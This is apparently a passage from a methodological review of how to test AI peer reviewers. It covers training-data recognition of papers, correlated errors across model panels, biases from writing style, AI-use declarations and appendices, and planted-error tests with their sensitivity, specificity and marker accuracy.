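Opus 4.6 also reported recognising 19 ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared online after its release, so they could not have been in its training data. Its result therefore has another possible explanation. Falsely identifying a paper as familiar may have led the model to rate it more highly, or a high rating may have made the model more likely to report recognising the paper.

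Recognition can also spoil an identity-swap audit. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, until they changed the titles and abstracts. If a model can identify who wrote a paper, removing the names does not make it anonymous, and an invented author line may have little effect because the model discounts it. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier exposure to a paper doesn't affect their comparison, since it is the same under every author description. That rules out differences in the model's familiarity with the text, but the model could still ignore a description it recognizes as false, and the audit would then understate the bias.

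Before the audit, the tester should ask the model to name each paper's authors. If the model recognises a paper, the tester should reword its title and abstract or leave it out. The tester should also turn off web search. Reviews of fully anonymous papers can still be unfair in other ways, for example if the model prefers a confident writing style or reacts to declared AI use.

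## Testing for errors that AI evaluators share or introduce

In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, an AI review cost 5.8 cents on average, so a conference could afford eight for every paper. Averaging eight reviews removes most of the noise if the reviewers make different mistakes, but it does not remove a mistake that several of them share. A tester therefore needs to know how often AI evaluators make the same mistakes, and whether they make mistakes that human reviewers don't.

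### How much a panel is worth

Suppose *n* evaluators score a paper. Each one's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² from the individual errors plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators that would do as well as the panel:

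effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of eight evaluators with *r* = 0.28 has an effective size of 8/2.96, or about 2.7. The effective size approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows, so adding evaluators cannot raise it above about 3.6.

| Evaluators | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.28 | *r* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
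| 100 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The formula leaves out errors that are the same for every paper, such as scoring everything a point too high. Such errors can occur even when *r* is zero.

### Eight models compared with human reviewers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from different families, which Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The study compared the models with the human judgments recorded at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

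Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. If their errors were as independent as humans' errors, eight such models would be worth about eight human reviewers. But their errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors, and together the models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. A model can therefore pass a held-out reviewer test on its own and still add little to a panel of other models.

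Wei and colleagues obtained this result by measuring the panel's agreement with independent human ratings and working out how many human reviewers would agree as well. They did not use the formula for effective panel size, but it would give the same range with an *r* between 0.24 and 0.33, if a human reviewer counts as one independent evaluator.

A tester can make a similar conversion with the Spearman–Brown formula. At ICLR 2027, two reviewers' ratings had an estimated correlation of 0.15. At that level, one reviewer's rating should have a correlation of 0.20 with the mean of two other reviewers' ratings. The correlation with that mean should rise to 0.26 for the average of two reviewers, 0.30 for three and 0.33 for four. An AI panel whose correlation with it was 0.28 would be worth between two and three reviewers.

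How many human reviewers an AI evaluator is worth depends on how noisy the humans are. Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 in Guo's ranking test, which by this conversion would make it worth about 16 reviewers by itself, or about one at the lower end of its confidence interval. Guo's sample of 99 papers is too small to overturn the result from 1,404 papers, but the figure of three reviewers is clearly not a fixed property of a model or panel.

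Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers miss each other's points too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a second human recovered only 25.8% of a reviewer's criticisms. At that rate, three humans working independently would still miss about 41% (0.742³), and eight would miss about 9%. The comparison is rough because the papers and the matching method differ, but it again puts the eight models close to three people. Newsroom America adds that the main measure doesn't count concerns that only the AI reviewers raised. It therefore can't show which side found more real problems.

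When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not agree better with human ratings. The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading the AI reviews, but a majority rejected it after reading the human reviews.

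Part of the gap between 11.2% and 5.8% is unsurprising, because the conferences' area chairs had based their decisions on those same human reviews. Unanimous disagreement also does not prove that all nine models were wrong, because a second committee would reverse many of the first committee's decisions. Some of the 11.2% may be papers that were lucky or unlucky in their human reviewers.

Wei and colleagues then tried six remedies, such as using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. The researchers conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns but advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a human involved.

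### False signs of shared error

Testers can easily overestimate *r* because they usually calculate a model's error as its score minus a human reference, which is itself noisy. If the human reviewers happened to rate a paper too low, every model will seem to have rated it too high.

Suppose two models have independent errors with a variance of 0.3, and both are scored against a reference whose noise has a variance of 0.4. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, all of it due to the noise in the reference. For two human reviewers whose independent errors have a variance of 0.85, the same reference produces a correlation of 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. The models' errors then look 1.8 times as correlated as the humans', only because the models are less noisy.

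A ratio near two is therefore convincing only if the researchers have first removed the noise in the reference. They can do this by comparing the first model with one human reviewer and the second model with another. If the two humans err independently, any remaining covariance comes from the models. The number of human reviewers the panel is worth is harder to explain away, since low noise would make the models more useful.

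Using a reference with very little noise also reduces the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

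People also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on three such datasets were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. More elaborate ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

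Some shared errors occur on items so hard that anyone would be likely to fail. Researchers disagree about how much of the shared error difficulty explains. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main dataset. With finer groups, it accounted for 13% to 34% across datasets. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that difficulty explained much more. Across 27,842 items, the models' median agreement beyond chance was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018.

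The disagreement may come from different meanings of "difficulty". Statistical models like the one Zinner used normally infer an item's difficulty from how many of the tested AI models fail on it. An item that is easy for people but that every AI model gets wrong then counts as difficult, and adjusting for difficulty removes the shared error that a tester wants to find. Disagreement among people is a better measure of difficulty for this purpose. It is better still to have people and AI models judge the same items, so that both face the same difficulty.

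### Whether a mixed panel helps

Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on labels for online products and found that errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). The 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though together they outperformed every individual judge.

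Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) show in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* why a tester should not choose a panel by its effective size alone. Their judges decided which of two AI answers was better in each of 400 cases with known labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
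| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Of the three panels, the one made up of leading models had the most correlated errors, even though its three models came from different companies. Its vote was still the most accurate because those models made the fewest errors. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but slightly lowered accuracy. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the leading models were barely better than the open ones, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

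If a few judges share a blind spot that the others lack, the average correlation between judges may fall even as their majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend checking judges on a small set of trusted examples before choosing how to combine their votes. They also warn against counting each vote as a separate observation when comparing two systems. In up to 28% of their comparisons, this mistake produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

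### Finding problems instead of averaging scores

A panel can be good at finding problems even if its scores are poor, because only one member has to notice each flaw, while an average score is reliable only if most members are right. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93, so their misses were only partly correlated. The seven errors that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The test did not count false alarms, which also add up when a conference pools several lists of criticisms.

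Models seem to share more blind spots when a criticism requires judgment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for AI agents. Three AI reviewers caught only 5–7% of the concerns that a model could verify, such as outdated facts, and at most 2.2% of those in the category that depended most on judgment. The files' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three reviewers missed and 55% of those that the AI caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial. Both percentages are inflated because the researchers selected valid concerns partly by whether authors had acted on them, but this does not obviously explain the difference.

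*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers' criticisms of a scientific paper overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have led the models to choose the same main points. But one AI reviewer covered about as much of a human's review as a second human did (27.1% against 25.8%), and about a quarter of its points were ones no human had raised. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel should therefore reduce the diversity of criticisms only slightly, while replacing the whole panel with models would reduce it much more.

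### Reviews that increasingly resemble one another

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They represented each review's language and meaning as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. Reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882 when AI wrote them and 0.811 when people did. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, with similarities of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for people. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

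Part of the difference between papers comes from comparing one model with many people, since anyone who reviewed 60 papers would repeat some phrases. This explanation matters little to authors, because a conference that relied on one model would give them all the same reviewer.

The two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of this gap would appear even if the AI reviewers differed from humans only in being less noisy. If both models tracked the human consensus with independent errors, a correlation of 0.49 between them would mean that each had a correlation of 0.70 with that consensus. Each would then have a correlation of about 0.27 with a single human reviewer as noisy as those at ICLR 2027. The actual correlation was 0.15, which suggests that the models share a standard that people do not, though with a sample of 60 papers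 the difference could be due to chance.

A similarity score depends on both the wording and the content of the reviews. To separate the two, Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a model to list the problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer lists eight problems, another lists five, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

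At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% a year later. Both samples come from the discussion phase, so they are comparable. Reviewers listed about as many problems as before, but a third review added only 5.46 new ones on average, down from 6.12. In 2026–2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

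Gusev checked two other explanations for the gap. The first was a shared style. Rewriting old human reviews with AI, while keeping their points, raised the overlap by less than one point, so style explains only part of the gap. The second was that reviewers who naturally write like a model might also raise common criticisms. In most years, however, reviews from before ChatGPT with high detector scores did not overlap more than others.

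These checks do not prove that AI caused the increase. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, and the detector flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. Overlap also rose from 10.8% to 14.5% among unflagged reviews, perhaps because the detector missed some AI use or because something else changed. Models also did the matching, although four different models all found an increase.

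Specialised training can make AI reviews even more alike. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for its own multi-agent system, and only 0.01–0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews narrowed a model's range of ratings and made its reviews more similar. That experiment covered one model family and two rounds of training. The paper also warns that more diverse reviews are not necessarily better, since reviewers can differ by making different mistakes.

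### Writing style

AI evaluators may also be influenced by features of a paper that have little to do with its science. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in two styles, one confident and one cautious, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and structure unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

All six AI evaluators preferred the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. At the researchers' threshold, it accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. GPT-5.5 showed a weaker preference, 20% against 8%.

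Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, so they were further from normal academic writing than the confident versions were. They also scored lowest on an automatic check of whether they kept the original meaning, although removing the hedges eliminated much of that shortfall.

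The same researchers tested English with features typical of native and non-native writers, without adding grammatical mistakes. None of the six models showed a significant preference. To check that the test could detect one, the researchers told three models to give weight to linguistic style, and all three then favoured the native version. Positive controls like this make negative results much more informative.

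No human reviewers read the rewritten papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others, in which people rated abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native. They also cite a simulated review by Sayegh and others that found a modest link between writing style and recommendations. Models may therefore be fairer than people about language proficiency. No comparable experiment shows whether people also prefer confident writing. Baumann and colleagues confirm that presentation alone can raise AI scores.

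### Declared use of AI

ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI. Leysen and colleagues changed only this statement in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, testing up to nine versions of it, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. The table shows how far ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell below those given when the statement said the authors had used no AI. For Jev, which returns probabilities, the table uses the most likely rating. The other models gave a rating without first writing a review.

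| AI reviewer | AI agent ran the research, authors checked it | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.14 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 | 0.52 |

In the first column, only the falls for Jev, Sonnet and Argon were statistically significant. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference, and the confidence intervals rule out an average penalty of more than 0.21 points. Flash's penalty for a paper written entirely by AI fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when Flash wrote a review before giving a rating.

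A small penalty can change many decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, then had one accepted paper at a time state that an AI agent had run the research. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of these papers rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the statement than after a second review without it. When the simulation ranked papers by Jev's average rating instead of its most likely one, the figure rose to 77 points. The average can take many more values, so a small fall is often enough to move a paper below its closest competitors.

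This may not be bias, since a reviewer might reasonably trust experiments less if an AI agent planned and ran them. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny, but the models lowered the rating without checking any code or data. Their argument is persuasive for a conference that wants honest statements, because authors have a reason to play down AI's role if the statement alone lowers their rating. The simplest remedy is to collect the statement but not show it to the AI reviewer.

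The researchers know of no experiment that has varied only this statement for human reviewers. The closest evidence they cite is from news articles, where a line disclosing AI help slightly lowered the ratings given by both people and models. Their other evidence does not isolate the statement's effect, so it can't show whether AI reviewers are harsher than people.

### Criticism drawn from the appendix

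Authors often put extra proofs, experiments and technical details in an appendix, which reviewers may treat as optional reading. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) traced each weakness in a review to the part of the paper it concerned. In AI reviews of 200 ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of weaknesses involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024.

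The gap is smaller for weaknesses that concern only the appendix, which made up 14.2% of the AI reviewers' points and 4.4% of the human reviewers' points. Most of the models' appendix criticism therefore also concerned the main text. The researchers also set different minimum appendix lengths, 15 pages for the AI-reviewed papers and 10 for the human-reviewed ones, because long appendices used to be rarer.

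Newer models rely more on appendices. The rate of appendix use was below 30% for GPT-5 and around 60–70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In reviews posted by people at ICLR, it rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027, after the newer models came out. Ghosh and colleagues infer that reviewers are copying points from AI. The timing is consistent with that, but it does not show which reviewers used a model.

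This habit is a distortion only if it leads the models to misjudge papers. An error in an appendix proof can invalidate the main result, and a reviewer deserves credit for finding one. Ghosh and colleagues object that the models mostly raised small technical points and rarely questioned why the research mattered. In a controlled test, researchers could move a passage between the main text and the appendix, then check whether the criticism or the score changed. People could review the same two versions for comparison.

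### Papers written by AI

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with papers that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. An AI reviewer, also a DeepSeek model, preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of the pairings and the human-written one in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. The AI reviewer also repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that people considered valuable, especially those discussing subjects such as risk and fairness.

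The papers differed in more than authorship. To save time, the researchers had the AI author predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Invented results can be cleaner than real ones, and a reviewer who sees only the paper may not be able to tell them apart. Using the same model family to write and review could also have increased the preference. The researchers ran further tests with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, but all these models are now old.

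Leysen and colleagues cite more recent evidence from real conferences, a 2026 analysis by Sharma, Joachims and Dean. AI-assisted reviews seemed more lenient towards AI-assisted papers until the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. The preference in the simulation may therefore not carry over to current models and real submissions.

A tester should examine AI-written text separately from a declaration of AI use, because the two can have opposite effects. The older models favoured AI-written papers, while the newer ones marked down papers that included a declaration of AI use.

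### Which distortions are new

To tell whether a model amplifies a human distortion or adds its own, a tester has to make the same change for people and models and compare how it affects their decisions. Few of these studies did this, so most can't show which of the two occurred.

| Finding | Human comparison | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors in scores | Human reviewers of the same papers had less correlated errors | Human distortion amplified |
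| Overlapping criticisms | Human reviewers of the same papers overlapped less | Human distortion amplified |
| Preference for AI-written papers | Human judges did not share it | New in the older models tested, uncertain in current ones |
| Reliance on the appendix | Human reviews of different, older papers | Probably new, but not yet shown to be an error |
| Preference for confident writing | Related studies, but not the same test | No verdict |
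| Penalty for declared AI use | None for reviewers of papers | No verdict |

It is also unclear whether AI evaluators share human reviewers' prestige bias, because no matched test has compared the two. Such a test would be easiest to run for bias about declared AI use. A conference could randomly vary whether human reviewers see the authors' real statements about AI use, give an AI reviewer the same versions, and compare how many decisions change for the human and AI reviewers.

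## Testing against errors and outcomes that are known

When an AI evaluator and human reviewers disagree about a paper, comparing them doesn't show who is right. A tester can instead plant an error in the paper and check whether the evaluator finds it, or wait to see what becomes of the paper, for instance how often other researchers cite it. But planted errors cover only flaws that someone can write into a text, and citations depend on much besides quality.

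### Building a planted-error test

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. Their procedure, with some additions from similar studies, runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses papers too recent for the models to have seen. Zubeldia and colleagues took each field's papers from a single day, after every model's training data ended.
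2. The tester plants errors of set kinds and severities, and checks that each one really is an error.
3. The tester spreads the errors over several copies, so that no copy is full of them. Each paper had three altered copies, usually with four errors each.
4. The tester keeps an unaltered copy as a control.
5. The evaluator reviews every copy without access to the original. *Beyond Imitation* warns that a system could otherwise find the published version and compare the two.
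6. The tester counts the planted errors that each review reports and the false alarms it raises on the unaltered copy.

The papers should also have few errors of their own, because a model that reports a real mistake instead of the planted one would be wrongly marked down. For this reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers that a conference had already accepted. Using accepted papers conflicts with the need for recent ones, since peer review takes months. One of the five models tested in *FLAWS* had training data that ran two months past the earliest papers in the set.

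Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency, at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. In a clear one, a 200-fold speed-up cut a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes instead of about 4. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140.

### Sensitivity and specificity

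Sensitivity is the share of flawed items that an evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it does not flag. A test should measure both, because an evaluator that flags every item has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

In Hamroun's study of 200 published journal articles, the AI reviewers found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws, but they also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles. If all the originals were sound, the specificity was only 24.4%. Some originals surely had real flaws, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, an editor learns little from a recommendation for major revision if most good articles get one too.

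*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar pattern outside science. AI reviewers of computer hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends measuring false rejections explicitly, since they are the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

An evaluator that makes many criticisms can look skilled if nobody counts its false alarms. In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 of the 100 planted errors and made 704 criticisms, about 70 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and made 227 criticisms, about 23 per paper. Nobody checked how many of the criticisms that weren't about planted errors were right.

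Specificity is hard to define for a written review, because a paper contains thousands of statements that a reviewer could leave alone. Zubeldia and colleagues instead report the share of an evaluator's flags on unaltered papers that were clearly false. They call this the false-positive rate, but it isn't 1 minus specificity, and it can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On the machine learning papers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from 9% to 13% because total flags fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69. The number of false flags per unaltered paper, which fell from 0.8 to 0.6, would be easier to interpret.

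### How many errors AI reviewers find

Zubeldia and colleagues tested three models with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software for checking calculations.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
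|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 978 lines | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 978 lines | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 978 lines | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, but the effect of the prompt still matters to testers because a detection rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Gemini found more than four times as many errors in the machine learning papers when the prompt told it what to check. A low score with the short prompt may mean only that the model wrote an ordinary report, which would not normally list every wrong digit.

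Skepthical's clearest advantage was in finding citation errors in astrophysics, where it found 46.7% of them and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to download and read the cited papers. Anthropic's coding tool could also have fetched them but, according to its logs, never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to have better built-in knowledge of the literature.

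OpenReviewer, a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found only 1.1% of the astrophysics errors and 1.7% of the machine learning ones. Its size may be the main reason, but the result still suggests that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper for errors.

*Beyond Imitation* uses a narrower kind of error on a larger scale. From 257 papers at five AI conferences, the researchers made 1,164 altered versions, each with one passage rewritten to contradict the rest of the paper. At first they picked sentences at random and had a model rewrite the surrounding paragraphs, but some of the resulting contradictions concerned a claim in the abstract and others a minor detail. So they had a model map each paper as a network, with the main claims at the centre and the supporting claims, evidence and methods linked to them. They measured an error's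 severity by counting the links between the altered passage and the nearest main claim, and treated more distant errors as less serious. AI reviewers found fewer of the distant errors.

### Whether the planted errors are fair

An error can be too easy to find for reasons unrelated to science. In *Beyond Imitation*, people read 50 of the paper's contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A model might flag a poorly fitting sentence because of the awkward join, not the mistake. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them, and made the test harder partly by deleting information.

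Other planted errors are hardly errors. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues' software changed "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" a cited work to "the parametric model introduced in" it. The new sentence is vaguer but still true, so a good referee has no reason to object. The software checked that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but these checks can't detect whether an edit introduced an error. Severity labels can mislead too. In machine learning, the reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of the clear ones, because many of the subtle ones were typos.

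*Tampered ML* (2026) has a good way to check planted flaws. Human experts see an original experiment design and a flawed version side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is fair and consequential. If experts can't pick the original even when they see both versions, the tester shouldn't fault an AI for missing the flaw when it sees only one.

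### How many errors people find

Neither Zubeldia and colleagues nor Litvak gave their altered papers to human reviewers, so we can't tell from their results whether the AI did better than people. The computer scientist Nihar Shah ran the experiment that comes closest to providing this comparison, and he describes it in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). He and his colleagues wrote a paper and made three versions, each with one major error in a key contribution. With the programme chairs' cooperation, the versions went through normal review at a leading AI conference and received 79 reviews.

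*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, reports that only one of the 79 reviews identified the error. That is a sensitivity of 1.3%, with a 95% interval extending up to about 7%. Shah said in a talk that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part and 19 called it sound, according to *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025). With the one who objected, these add up to 74, so this account leaves five reviews unexplained. Most of the reviewers may never have checked the faulty part, but the 19 who called it sound are harder to excuse.

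OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, found one of the three errors in every run, found another only when directed to the right section, and never found the third. It still did better than nearly all the human reviewers, but three errors are too few for a reliable comparison, and Shah warns against generalising.

Medical reviewers have done much better than 1.3%. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that each of the three test papers had nine planted major errors, of which reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 on average, or roughly 30%. Reviewers did no better on unplanted flaws in a study that *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites, where they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

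Counting only the planted errors a reviewer reports can make the reviewer look worse than they are. A reviewer in another *BMJ* test, which used eight planted errors, recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look further if the journal wanted more. That review gave an editor all they needed to decide whether to publish. A tester should therefore also count how many flawed papers a reviewer recommends rejecting because of a planted error.

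A fair comparison also requires giving humans and AI matching instructions. Xi and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was poor at finding errors when asked to review a paper as a whole, but did better when told to look for them. Shah's reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, while GPT-5.5 had 978 lines of instructions, so comparing their 1.3% with its 81.1% would exaggerate the AI's lead even if the papers were the same. The AI would probably still lead in a fair comparison, but we don't know by how much.

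### Who marks the test

When there are thousands of reviews, another AI usually decides whether each one mentions a planted error. This AI also makes mistakes, so it needs testing in the same way as the evaluator.

Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, which decided by majority vote. One of the researchers then marked all the reviews of one randomly chosen paper without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, or 96.2%. But in all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so about one in nine of the panel's 46 credited detections was wrong by the researcher's judgment.

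In *Beyond Imitation*, the marker was OpenAI's o3, which erred in the opposite direction, recognising only 86.8% of the cases in which the researchers' own system had found the contradiction. For 99.9% of reviews of unaltered papers, it correctly answered that the review had not found the contradiction. That is an easy test, because those papers have no contradiction to find. A review that criticises the altered passage for some other reason is harder to mark.

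The marker's own sensitivity and specificity determine how far it distorts the result:

measured detection rate = true rate × marker's sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − marker's specificity)

The panel accepted five of the 91 detections that the researcher rejected, a specificity of 94.5%, and its sensitivity was 100%. An evaluator that actually finds half of all errors would score 53% when marked by the panel and 43% when marked by o3. A ten-point gap between two studies could therefore come entirely from the markers. The correction for marker error is rough, because one paper is a small sample and the panel may be more generous to some systems than to others.

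False alarms are much harder to mark because there is no answer key for them. Zubeldia and colleagues' panel members had correlations of at least 0.90 with one another when judging whether a review mentioned a planted error, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when judging whether a general criticism of an unaltered paper was false. No human checked the verdicts on general criticisms. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical criticisms, so Skepthical's false-positive rates, which were among the lowest at 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, are partly self-assessed.

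At least two people should mark a random sample of decisions drawn from many papers, without knowing which system wrote each review. The sample should include both credited and uncredited detections, because a marker can wrongly give credit or wrongly withhold it.

### What planted errors leave out

A high detection rate doesn't measure how well an evaluator judges originality, and it may not show that the evaluator finds the errors that matter most. Litvak drew errors evenly from a list of 62 types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers, and models may be worst at the most common ones. *RTLReviewBench* found that tests with real bugs revealed misses that tests with artificial bugs did not, and recommends using real defects where possible.

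For papers, the nearest equivalent is work that its authors have withdrawn because of a mistake. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes often don't say exactly what was wrong, and that finding out takes a lot of expert time. One such collection has 91 errors from 83 papers. It contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't test whether an evaluator catches errors that everyone misses.

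Some errors don't show in the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on papers produced by AI research systems, some of which had hidden flaws in their methods. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would score about 50%. With records of how the research was done, accuracy rose to 81.5%. An evaluator can read a paper well and still miss such a flaw, so the remedy is to give it the code and logs.

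### Citations as a test

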